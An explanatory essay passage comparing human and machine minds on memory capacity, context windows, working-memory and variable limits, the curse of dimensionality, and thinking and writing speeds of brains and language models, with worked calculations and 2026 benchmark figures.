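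The rate also depends on what the model has to memorise. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds only about 0.8 bits per parameter in 96 training runs on random labels, which were modelled on the work of Morris and colleagues.

| What the model memorised | Bits per parameter | Total for a trillion parameters |
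|---|---|---|
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.8 | 100 gigabytes |
| Made-up facts (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 250 gigabytes |
| Random tokens, 16-bit parameters (Morris and colleagues) | 3.5 | 440 gigabytes |
| Random tokens, 32-bit parameters (Morris and colleagues) | 3.8 | 480 gigabytes |

Ten trillion tokens of training text contain about 5 terabytes of information after compression, so even at 3.6 bits per parameter the model could memorise at most 9 per cent of it. For the rest, it has to learn patterns that many texts share. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text began to improve on unseen text at about the point where the training data exceeded their capacity to memorise. They suggest that a model has to share information between passages when it can't store each one separately.

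The figure of 3.6 trillion bits is 3,600 times Landauer's billion and about 650 times less than the synapse count. The comparison with Landauer is fairer, because both methods count only what the learner can give back and subtract what a good guesser would get right anyway. But the learners studied for different lengths of time. Landauer's subjects had seen the material briefly, and people often remember a piece of gossip after hearing it once. In one of the runs by Morris and colleagues, a model with 8 million parameters saw each of 8 million sequences about 250 times and still stored only a little over half as much as it did from smaller sets. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

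### The context window

A model can use a new fact after one reading if the fact is in its context window. Commercial models with windows of about a million tokens have been available since 2024 and are no longer unusual. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or seven or eight books.

This takes far more memory than the text itself. As the model reads, each layer produces two lists of numbers for every token, called the *key* and the *value*. The key helps later tokens find this one, and the value is the information they take from it. The software keeps both so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. The memory needed is

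2 × layers × numbers per list × bytes per number × tokens.

A fairly large model might have 80 layers and store two lists of 1,024 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number. That takes about 330 kilobytes per token, although the token itself is about four bytes of text. A single conversation that fills a window of a million tokens takes about 330 gigabytes. Engineers can reduce this by storing the numbers less precisely or by limiting some layers to recent tokens, at some risk of losing detail.

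The number of comparisons grows even faster. If a model compares every token with all the earlier ones, doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the comparisons, and a million tokens involve about 500 billion pairs in each full layer.

A model that accepts a million tokens may still use them poorly. Models usually find a sentence easily if it shares distinctive words with the question, but they make more mistakes when finding it takes an inference. Suppose a novel describes a lobster soup on page 40 and mentions on page 300 that one guest is allergic to shellfish. A question about who should have refused the first course matches neither page very closely. Models also make more mistakes when the text contains similar but irrelevant passages, or when the answer draws on many parts of the text. A model that finds each fact 99 per cent of the time will find all of fifty independent facts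 only about 60 per cent of the time.

The arithmetic inside the model explains part of this. A layer scores each earlier token for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. If one relevant token scores s points higher than each of n irrelevant ones, its weight is eˢ/(eˢ + n). To get half of the total weight, it needs a lead of about 7 points over a thousand irrelevant tokens, and about 14 over a million. Training can teach a model to separate scores this sharply, but very long documents are rarer than short ones, so the model gets less practice at the lengths that require the largest leads. How far accuracy falls varies widely between models and tasks, so the advertised size of a context window is a poor guide to how much of it a model can use.

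### Why most models stop learning

Developers could keep adjusting a model's parameters during ordinary use instead of leaving them fixed, but each parameter helps store many things. Training only on new material therefore changes parameters that older knowledge depends on, and performance on earlier tasks can collapse. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. It resembles the way new memories overwrite old ones in synapses, though some forgetting may help people learn.

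There are also practical reasons not to let a model keep learning after its release. Many people use the same copy of a model's parameters, so a model that learned from one customer's documents might reveal them to another, and a malicious user could teach it falsehoods. Developers also test a model before they release it, and the results apply less and less if the model keeps changing.

Researchers working on *continual learning* try to make models learn new things without losing old ones. Some mix old examples in with the new, which protects earlier knowledge but requires keeping the old data and training on it again. Others limit how much important parameters can change, or freeze the original model and train a small set of added parameters. These methods reduce forgetting in experiments, but the more firmly a method protects old knowledge, the less room the model has to absorb anything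 new. None of them removes the limit on total capacity that Morris and colleagues measured, although developers can raise it by adding parameters.

Most products instead rely on notes in outside files. This works well for facts such as a customer's address or the state of a project, but less well for skills. Reading detailed notes on a hundred piano lessons doesn't teach someone to play the piano, and a model that rereads its notes on an unfamiliar programming language may similarly know the rules without being fluent.

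### Would a larger working memory give more insight?

Bostrom suggests that a larger working memory might let a machine directly grasp what people have to work out step by step. Arithmetic gives this some support. Four things form six pairs, while a hundred form 4,950. Someone who can compare only four things at a time would need to go through at least 825 groups to check every pair, and would probably lose track without notes. A mind that held all hundred could compare them at once. Sotala (2012) reaches a similar view from hardware in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, arguing that extra parallel computing power may not make a mind faster but could act as a larger working memory, letting it consider more in each decision.

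People can grasp complex things at a glance with only four chunks in working memory. A strong chess player sees a threatened king where a beginner sees a dozen separate pieces, because after years of practice the player has stored the pattern in memory as a single unit. If intuition works this way, a machine would gain it mainly by learning the right patterns, and a larger working memory would help most in new situations for which nobody has yet learned any.

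A problem can be hard even when all the information is in view. All 81 squares of a sudoku are visible on the page, but the solver still has to work out what each possible digit implies for the others. A person who could hold twenty tentative digits in mind would solve it faster and with less rubbing out, but would still have to work in steps. Similarly, language models can hold several books in their context windows at once, yet they often do better on hard problems when they write out their working before answering.

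The claim seems right about relationships that only show up when many things are considered together, but weaker about conclusions that depend on a long chain of reasoning. Bostrom's caution about comparing human and computer memory also applies to the context window, since having a million tokens in a window is not equivalent to holding a million chunks in working memory.

### The most that matter can store

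By the Bekenstein bound, a sphere of radius R containing total energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. A brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and has roughly the volume of a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres. Putting in all the energy equivalent to its mass (E = mc²) gives about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. This is about 10²⁷ times the estimate from synapses, and 10³³ times Landauer's.

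A maximum this high doesn't help estimate what a brain really stores. *The Storage Capacity of Neural Systems* (2014), a blog post, also arrives at about 10⁴² for the number of quantum states in a brain. Its final figure of 10²⁰ bits is a guess, made by splitting the difference between the number of synapses and the number of molecules.

The bound also does not restrict any machine that engineers know how to design. Nearly all of the energy in the calculation is in atomic nuclei, where neither a brain nor a chip can use it to store information. A brain-sized device that stored one bit in every atom would hold about 10²⁶ bits. That is tens of billions of times the synapse estimate, but less than a quadrillionth of what Bekenstein's formula allows.

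## How many variables people and machines can handle at once

The word "dimension" has three meanings in arguments about what minds can handle. It can mean one of the variables that a person must relate to one another in a single step of thought, such as price and hunger when choosing a restaurant. It can mean an independent direction in which a set of data varies. It can also mean one of the numbers in a model's internal representation, or one pattern of activity in a brain. These meanings are easy to confuse. A language model that represents each token with 4,000 numbers is not relating 4,000 variables at once. Brain activity varies in many directions even in a person who can relate only four variables.

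### Four interacting variables

*Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) proposed that the difficulty of a thought depends on how many interacting variables a person has to consider together. If your choice of restaurant depends only on how much money you have, you are relating two variables. If you also spend more on important occasions, but mainly when you have plenty of money, you are relating three. If hunger also makes you extravagant, except when you are really poor, you are relating four. You can't consider these influences separately, because the effect of each depends on the others. Based on earlier research on memory and visual search, Halford and his co-authors expected a soft limit of about four variables.

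In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading statistical graphs. Participants saw bar graphs of made-up data on everyday topics and completed sentences describing them. A simple graph might show a two-way interaction, such as a preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones that is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, that difference between carrot and chocolate cake would depend on a third variable, such as whether the cakes were iced. Although the topics were familiar, the patterns were new, so participants had no ready-made chunks to rely on.

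Each variable had two values, so a three-way interaction took eight bars and a four-way interaction took sixteen. To check that extra bars did not cause any difficulty, the researchers compared a three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, and a four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems, keeping the total number of bars equal in each comparison.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the experiment, quotes one participant as saying "I kept losing information". In *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (2007), Halford, Cowan and Andrews proposed that this limit is related to the limit on working memory. On their account, reasoning depends on how many links between items a person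 can keep active.

The evidence for a sharp decline is stronger than the evidence for a limit of exactly four variables. In 1998, Halford and colleagues counted the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction involved four variables. By that rule, the participants who struggled with four-way interactions in 2005 were handling five. A study of thirty people doing one kind of task is too limited to resolve a difference of one variable, though an earlier survey had similar results. When Halford and colleagues asked 30 experienced academics and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence, ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way.

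### Getting round the limit

People regularly understand things that involve far more than four variables, and one way is by chunking. Velocity is distance divided by time, a relation among three variables, but a driver can read it as a single number on a dial. A physics student can then learn acceleration as the change in velocity over time, and force as mass times acceleration, without relating more than four variables at a time. However, people can't use the relations inside a chunk until they unpack it. To work out how velocity changes when the distance grows and the time shrinks, the driver has to treat it as distance divided by time again.

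The other way is to work in steps. Suppose that five switches control one light, and flipping any of them turns it on or off. You can't tell whether the light is on from the positions of any four switches. Someone who knows the rule can handle this five-way interaction by counting how many switches are up, while someone who doesn't faces a table of 32 combinations with no obvious pattern. The steps are easy here, but devising them requires some understanding of how the switches work together. Halford and colleagues argue that people often can't plan a procedure for a structure they can't represent.

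Only some relations can be split into simpler ones without losing information. Suppose John plays tennis at the school and football in the park, and Mark plays football in the park. Two lists, one of who plays what and one of where each game is played, preserve all of this. If Mark starts playing football at the school as well, the lists wrongly imply that John might play football there too. A person then has to consider player, game and place together.

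When people can neither chunk nor split a problem, they may simplify it and miss an important interaction. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warns that people coordinating fire-fighting could do this under time pressure and make the wrong decision.

The limit may be so low because each added variable multiplies the number of units needed to represent a relation. In one of the neural network models that Halford and colleagues consider, a relation among k variables takes nᵏ⁺¹ units, where n is the length of the list of numbers that represents each item. If n is 100, four variables take ten billion units and five take a trillion, about ten times the number of neurons in a human brain. The brain may not store relations in this way, but the calculation shows how adding just one variable could exceed a mind's capacity.

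Language models also handle many variables in stages, since their layers compare tokens in pairs and then combine the results rather than building tables of this kind. Ordinary statistical software can fit an interaction among twenty variables directly. But twenty variables with two values each have 1,048,576 combinations, and without assumptions about the pattern, the fit requires data on most of them.

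### Finding the way in four-dimensional space

Halford also told the University of Queensland that people can conceive of at most four dimensions and could not understand a five-dimensional world. Here he shifts from variables in a reasoning problem to dimensions of space. His 1998 theory gives a reason to separate the two, because it excludes specialised processes such as vision, which handle much more information at once than deliberate reasoning.

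In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, Aflalo and Graziano (2008) tested whether people could learn to navigate four-dimensional space. Five people practised navigating mazes on their home computers, typically for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. Each maze was a corridor with four straight stretches and three right-angle bends. One bend went left or right, one went up or down, and one went along the fourth dimension, in a direction the researchers called "hot" or "cold". Shades of red and blue helped participants judge position in that dimension.

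At the end of the corridor, participants had to point back to the start, which they could no longer see. Random pointing gives an average error of 90 degrees, but someone with perfect three-dimensional skills could ignore one stretch of the corridor and still do much better. If all the stretches were equally long, ignoring one would give an error of 30 degrees, and in simulations with the actual mazes the average error was 28 degrees. Participants therefore had to do better than 28 degrees to show any four-dimensional ability.

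Four of the five did, with average errors between 7.6 and 16.8 degrees over their last ten mazes. The best reached 7.6 degrees after 52 mazes and just over an hour and a half of play. The fifth was still at 28.1 degrees after 164 mazes. Participants could not have succeeded by treating "hot" and "cold" as a separate label, like a smell, because every turn rotated the dimensions into one another, so a stretch of corridor that ran towards "hot" could end up on the participant's left.

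People with a basic knowledge of geometry have learned, with very little practice and no feedback, to judge the lengths of lines and the angles between them in a four-dimensional space displayed in virtual reality. They used information from the fourth dimension and seemed to rely on mental images instead of algebra, though the images were crude and faded quickly.

These experiments involved four dimensions, so they don't disprove Halford's claim about five. They do show that human spatial ability is not limited to the three dimensions in which people evolved. Algebra lets people work with many more. The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences along each dimension, and people can calculate it on paper for three dimensions or three thousand.

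### Why more dimensions need more data

Measuring the temperature at every kilometre along a ten-kilometre road takes ten thermometers. Covering a ten-kilometre square at the same spacing takes a hundred, and covering a cube takes a thousand. A baker who wanted to try every combination of ten amounts of each of twenty ingredients would have to bake 10²⁰ loaves. This exponential growth with the number of variables is called the *curse of dimensionality*, and it affects both people and machines.

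Learning is possible because real data usually vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. A colour photograph with a million pixels contains three million numbers. But if someone photographs a mug on a turntable from a fixed position, only the mug's angle changes from one picture to the next. The *intrinsic dimension* of a dataset is the number of independent ways in which it varies, which is one for these photographs.

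Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, used intrinsic dimension to explain why larger neural networks make smaller errors, and why the improvement is so slow. A *manifold* here is the smooth, lower-dimensional surface on which the data lie. Suppose a network divides this surface into N small regions and fits a simple function in each one. If the surface has d dimensions and each region has width s, then

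N = s⁻ᵈ, so s = N⁻¹ᐟᵈ.

Many networks in effect fit a straight line, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, within each region. When the true function is smooth, the gap between the curve and the straight line shrinks with s², so the squared error shrinks with s⁴. Substituting for s gives

error ∝ N⁻⁴ᐟᵈ.

Sharma and Kaplan take N to be the number of parameters. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri et al., 2021) extends the argument to the number of training examples. In both cases, "error" excludes the part caused by noise in the data, which no learner can remove. Halving this error takes 2ᵈᐟ⁴ times as many parameters or examples.

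| Intrinsic dimension | Increase needed to halve the error | Error left after a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times | 0.1 per cent |
| 8 | 4 times | 3 per cent |
| 20 | 32 times | 25 per cent |
| 40 | 1,024 times | 50 per cent |
| 53 | about 9,700 times | 59 per cent |

The relation assumes that either data or parameters are in short supply, but not both, because a shortage of one limits the benefit of adding more of the other. Bahri and colleagues also describe situations in which the intrinsic dimension hardly matters. With a sufficiently wide network, for example, the remaining excess error can fall in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports both patterns in one family of chemistry models. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to model size, but only as the 0.54 power of the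 amount of data, so halving it takes 3.6 times as much data. If 0.54 is 4/d, the chemical data have about seven intrinsic dimensions.

### How well the theory fits

The theory needs an independent measurement of d. Otherwise, as Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge, anyone could choose the value that makes the formula work. They estimated d from a trained network's representations of the data, by comparing each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second nearest. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away about half the time in one dimension, but only about once in a thousand times in ten dimensions.

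In a controlled test, networks of various sizes were trained to imitate other networks that had random parameters and between 2 and 19 input features. The measured dimension closely matched the prediction.

The fit is much worse for language. In earlier research on language models, the error fell in inverse proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.076. If that exponent equals 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions, then d is about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90, and they give only a lower bound because the method becomes unreliable with so many dimensions. This result does not contradict the theory, which predicts only that the exponent is at least 4/d. But the formula is not much use for planning, because at 90 dimensions it implies that halving the error would take about six million times as many parameters, while the observed rate implies about nine thousand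 times as many.

One possible reason is that language splits into parts that a network can learn separately. If a task with 40 dimensions consists of ten independent problems with four dimensions each, it counts as a four-dimensional task in the theory. Halving the error then takes twice as many parameters, rather than the 1,024 times as many needed if the task could not be split. People benefit in a similar way when they break a problem into steps. Language models may also superimpose several sets of features in the same numbers, which would make the measured dimension too high.

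*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) instead equates intrinsic dimension with the inverse of the scaling exponent, up to a constant, so data with very many independent components can still have a low intrinsic dimension. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the causes of such scaling laws as poorly understood, with at least three competing explanations. So 4/d is a reasonable guide to learning a smooth function that doesn't split into parts, but it can't predict how quickly language models will improve.

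The curse of dimensionality does not depend on this theory. If a problem really has 40 inseparable dimensions, a faster mind will get through the examples sooner but will still need about as many as a slower one.

### Dimensions inside brains and models

In 2019, Carsen Stringer and other neuroscientists published recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at thousands of photographs. They identified the pattern of joint activity that accounted for the most variation, then the one that accounted for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each pattern is one dimension of the brain's response. The nth pattern accounted for roughly 1/n as much variation as the first, with no sharp cut-off.

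If a thousand patterns of activity follow the 1/n rule, the first ten account for 39 per cent of the variation and the first hundred for 69 per cent. We could count a thousand dimensions, since every pattern contributes something, but a common measure of effective dimension, which divides the square of the total variance by the sum of the patterns' squared variances, gives only 34.

Spreading activity more evenly across more dimensions lets a brain distinguish more images, but if the later patterns were too strong, a tiny change in an image could abruptly change the response. Activity in the mouse recordings was close to the point where this would start.

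The figure of at least 90 dimensions for language models comes from distances between neighbouring points, so it isn't comparable with either number for the mice. We can't conclude from these figures that a model's representation is richer or poorer than a brain's.

The number of dimensions in a representation can still be a constraint, for example in search software. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. The software computes an embedding for each document in advance, and another for the user's query. It multiplies the query's embedding by each document's entry by entry, adds up the products, and returns the documents with the highest totals.

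With one number per document, a query can only rank the documents in ascending or descending order, so only two documents can come first. With two numbers, 100 documents can be shown as points spaced around a circle, with the query as an arrow from the centre. The top two results are always neighbours, so the software can return only 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Four numbers are enough in theory to return any pair, but the differences between the documents' scores can become too small for the software to use reliably.

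The limit is much tighter for larger combinations of documents. If 100 documents are each represented by ten numbers, at most about 3.5 × 10¹³ of the roughly 10³⁰ possible sets of documents can be the top results, however good the training. In 2025, Orion Weller and colleagues proved that for any fixed embedding size, there are some combinations of documents that no query can return exactly.

A clerk with time to read every document can pick out any combination of them, because the clerk knows the question before reading. Engineers can partly match this ability in search software by storing several embeddings for each document, adding a keyword search, or having a language model read the most promising documents alongside the query. These methods take more storage or computing than the popular design to which the limit applies, but they show that the limit does not apply to machines in general.

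### A signal that eye specialists had missed

In 2018, researchers at Google reported that a neural network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it could nearly always tell which was which. Eye specialists had examined such photographs for decades without knowing that they contained this information.

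Other researchers later built a network that did the same and tested it on photographs from a different source. It still performed well, but was less accurate when disease affected the fovea, the small central area that people use for sharp vision. The fovea therefore probably provides part of the signal. Researchers in Japan found that a simple formula combining ordinary measurements, such as colours and the angles of blood vessels, predicted sex better than chance, though less accurately than the networks.

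Many weak clues can add up to a strong one. Suppose men and women differ on some measurement of the eye by 0.3 standard deviations, much less than the variation within each sex. Guessing someone's sex from that measurement alone would be right about 56 per cent of the time. With n independent measurements of the same quality, the combined difference grows with the square root of n, so four measurements raise the accuracy to 62 per cent and a hundred raise it to 93 per cent. The gain would be smaller in practice because real measurements of one eye overlap. Even so, a specialist who checked each feature separately could easily dismiss features that are informative together.

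Once researchers know which measurements matter, a person with a ruler and a calculator can add up a hundred clues one at a time, without holding them all in mind. People may also learn to recognise some of the clues by eye. But if the signal depended on how dozens of features interact, a list of measurements would not be enough. The Japanese formula shows that part of the signal is simple, but the networks' higher accuracy could come from interactions or just from more weak clues.

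## How fast people and machines can think

A mind that can relate only four variables at a time can still solve a large problem if it takes enough steps, so the speed of each step matters. In Bostrom's comparison of components, a 2 GHz processor cycles ten million times as often as a neuron firing at its peak rate of 200 Hz, and light travels 2.5 million times as fast as the quickest nerve signals. Yet the leading commercial models of 2026 write only about 15 to 20 times as fast as a person talks.

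### Why component speeds mislead

A processor does much less work per clock tick than a neuron does per impulse. A neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses before it fires, while a simple processor might add two numbers in one tick. Suppose a brain has 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each passes on one impulse a second on average, and each impulse counts as one addition. A 2 GHz processor that does one addition per tick is ten million times as fast as a neuron, but it would need 250,000 seconds, or nearly three days, to get through one second of brain activity. Real chips compensate by doing many thousands of operations per tick, which helps only if the work can run in parallel.

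The ratio of signal speeds overstates machines' advantage because machines are much bigger than brains. A nerve signal at 120 metres a second crosses a brain in about a millisecond. A signal in a cable, at roughly 70 per cent of light speed, crosses a 100-metre data centre in about half a microsecond. The crossing is a little over 2,000 times faster, although light travels 2.5 million times as fast as the nerve signal.

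The calculation on the If Anyone Builds It website, which arrives at a mind 10,000 times as fast as a person, avoids the first problem by assuming that every neuron has its own transistors, so that all the neurons can update at once. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that scientists don't agree on how many transistors it takes to simulate the process that determines whether a neuron fires, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in a row. Physics may well permit such a machine, but its design would be very different from that of existing ones. A large AI chip has around 200 billion transistors, so even one transistor per synapse would take 2,500 chips. Existing machines store their parameters in memory and fetch them to a shared set of arithmetic units, and the fetching takes most of the time.

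### A hundred steps in half a second

A neuron firing 200 times a second produces an impulse every five milliseconds. Someone who recognises a friend's face in half a second therefore has time for at most a hundred sequential neural steps. In the passage that AI Impacts reprinted, Bostrom says that anything the brain does in under a second can't use many more than a hundred sequential steps, and may use only a few dozen. An ordinary computer program can run through a hundred steps before it loads the first row of a photograph. The brain needs so few steps because billions of neurons can work on each one.

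The argument is better evidence about how brains work than about what they can achieve. It counts only impulses, although a neuron also does some processing in its branches before it fires. It also matters less for slow thought, since an hour allows 720,000 neural steps. But people perform the deliberate steps of a long calculation far more slowly than that, and Bostrom points out that many of the most useful algorithms are hard to run in parallel. A mind that combined the brain's pattern recognition with fast serial processing would do such work much more efficiently.

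Adding processors is no substitute for serial speed. Sotala illustrates this with Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a task can run in parallel on n processors, the task finishes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

times as fast as on one processor. When 95 per cent of the work is parallel, a thousand processors make it about 20 times as fast, and a million do hardly any better. In practice, as Sotala notes, the parallel part tends to grow with the problem, so extra processors may let a machine tackle a larger problem in the same time even if they can't solve the old one sooner.

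Language models are closer to brains in this respect than to ordinary programs. A model with 80 layers passes each token through 80 stages in order, roughly as many steps as a brain can take in half a second. At 80 tokens a second, the model completes 6,400 stages a second, about 32 times the brain's 200 steps. The comparison is loose, because a layer does several operations in sequence and involves far more arithmetic than one impulse. But a ratio of 32 is much closer to the speed differences people observe than a ratio of ten million.

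### Why evolution did not make brains faster

Nerve fibres need more energy and space to carry signals faster. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, doubles its energy use but makes the signals only about 40 per cent faster. If that rule held at every width, signals ten times as fast would need fibres a hundred times as wide, which would use a hundred times the energy and fill ten thousand times the space.

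Packing neurons closer together would shorten the distance signals travel, but the fibres that carry them, called axons, can't get much thinner. An axon carries an impulse by opening channels in its membrane, and heat makes some of them open at random. In a thin enough axon, one accidental opening can set off an impulse. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at about 150 to 200 nanometres across. The thinnest axons in the brain are already close to that, and probably produce about six false impulses a second.

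Some evidence suggests that communication inside the brain limits human thought. Scientific American describes brain-imaging research from 2009 in which people with more direct connections between brain areas tended to have higher IQs or better working memories. However, the working-memory study had only 29 participants, and direct connections might help by losing less information rather than by carrying it faster.

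### How much computation a brain does

Engineers measure computing power in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Each operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do everything a brain can.

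Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate based on counting the operations of the brain's parts. With 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, one impulse a second at each and two operations per impulse, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. All three numbers are uncertain, and he finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He also scaled up from software that imitates the retina or the visual cortex, and used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that his choice of experts may have favoured low numbers.

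His estimates are for matching a brain's abilities by any method. Copying a particular brain in detail would probably take much more computing power, and Sotala cites a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s for that.

Current hardware is already in Carlsmith's range. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research division, describes a typical AI chip as doing 2.25 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that is enough arithmetic for two brains. But storing one byte for each of 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses takes 500 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a chip. Reading it all once at 8 terabytes a second takes over a minute.

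Carlsmith's estimates don't cover memory or the speed of reading it, which he treats as separate requirements. He mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapse strengths in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate its wiring at every time step. Even with enough memory, someone would have to create the right software, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard.

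### How fast a language model can write

Memory also determines how fast a language model writes. To produce one token, the hardware has to use every active parameter, meaning every parameter that the model applies to that token. The parameters usually don't fit in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, so the chip fetches them again for each new token. For a single request, this gives

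tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the active parameters,

where *memory bandwidth* is the amount of data that the memory can deliver each second. With 100 gigabytes of parameters and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second, each token takes at least 12.5 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 80 tokens a second.

The arithmetic takes hardly any of that time. At one byte per parameter, 100 gigabytes is 100 billion parameters, and each needs a multiplication and an addition. The chip that Davies and colleagues describe could do all 200 billion operations in under a tenth of a millisecond, so it would spend more than 99 per cent of the time waiting for data. When the chip reads a prompt, it can apply each parameter to many tokens at once. If arithmetic were the only limit, it could read about 11,000 tokens a second with the same model.

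Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate this ceiling for a model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. Given the chips' bandwidth, the ceiling is 24 tokens a second on Nvidia's H100 and 57 on the newer B200. Storing each parameter in four bits quadruples both figures, a larger gain than most new generations of hardware provide, but it can reduce accuracy somewhat.

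Long conversations slow a model down because, for each new token, it has to read the keys and values of earlier tokens as well as its own weights. If the keys and values for a full window of a million tokens take up 330 gigabytes, the 100-gigabyte model has to read 430 gigabytes for every token it writes, and its maximum speed falls from 80 tokens a second to about 19.

Splitting the parameters among many chips shortens the reading time, because each chip reads only a share. But the chips must then combine their partial results several times in every layer before any can continue. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) and Davies and colleagues therefore calculate the time per token as the larger of the reading time and the arithmetic time, plus the communication delay. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, each lasting 0.2 microseconds in a small group of chips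 and 1.5 microseconds in a large one. The table applies those assumptions to the 100-gigabyte model, with 80 layers and a short context.

| Chips | Reading time per token | Communication delay | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | none | 80 |
| 8 | 1.56 ms | 0.05 ms | 620 |
| 32 | 0.39 ms | 0.36 ms | 1,330 |
| 128 | 0.10 ms | 0.36 ms | 2,200 |

A delay of ten microseconds per exchange, the longest that Davies and colleagues consider, would cut the output of 128 chips from more than 10,000 tokens a second to only 400. Their model leaves out software overheads, so real systems will be slower. Even with this generous assumption, they conclude that hardware alone can reach 2,000 tokens a second or more for one user, and that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

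Some such algorithms are already in use. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. If the large model accepts an average of three tokens per pass, each reading of its parameters produces three tokens, which raises a ceiling of 80 to 240. *Diffusion* models produce a rough draft of a whole passage and refine many tokens at once.

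### Speeds measured in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, has listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second on its strongest setting, and another of the company's pages gives 71. Speed varies with the provider's hardware and the number of users. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, and about 2.5 times that in fast mode. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 tokens a second for a model that uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token.

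Mercury 2, a diffusion model from the company Inception, is much faster. The news digest AI := Driven (2026) reports that Inception puts the model's speed at 1,009 tokens a second and that Artificial Analysis measured about 655.

We can compare these speeds with human speeds by converting words to tokens at three quarters of a word per token. *SiFAR* (2026), a paper on reducing the delay between chips, gives human reading speed as 4 to 7 tokens a second.

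| Activity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Person typing, 120 words a minute | 2.7 |
| Person narrating, 160 words a minute | 3.6 |
| Person reading | 4–7 |
| Claude Opus 5 writing | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra writing, strongest setting | 54–71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro writing | 78 |
| Mercury 2 writing | 655 |

These speeds measure how fast a model writes, and a model that writes quickly can still take a long time to finish a task. A model that produces 10,000 tokens of working before it answers takes more than two minutes at 71 tokens a second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, in which Astra took about 40 minutes per task and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75. Astra also scored higher, at 72.6 per cent against 65.7. Users who want a task finished sooner may therefore gain more from a model that needs fewer steps than from one that writes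 each token faster.

### One fast answer or many slow ones

A chip can apply each parameter it fetches to many users' requests before fetching the next, so providers process requests in batches. If each reading of the 100-gigabyte model serves 32 people and their conversations are short, the chip can generate nearly 80 tokens a second for each person, or about 2,500 in all. Larger batches raise the total further, but each user's text arrives more slowly because the chip has to read every user's context separately.

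Davies and colleagues calculate how fast a model with 70 billion parameters could write on 128 chips. With short contexts, it could write 2,100 tokens a second for one user, or 822,000 a second in total for nearly 20,000 users, each receiving 42. That total is as much text as 230,000 people could speak in the same time. If each conversation fills 128,000 tokens, the total falls to 26,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 users at that speed.

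The total number of tokens per second across all copies of a model measures their combined output, not how fast each one thinks. A thousand copies, each writing 42 tokens a second, can read a thousand documents at once, but none of them finishes a long proof sooner than a single copy would.

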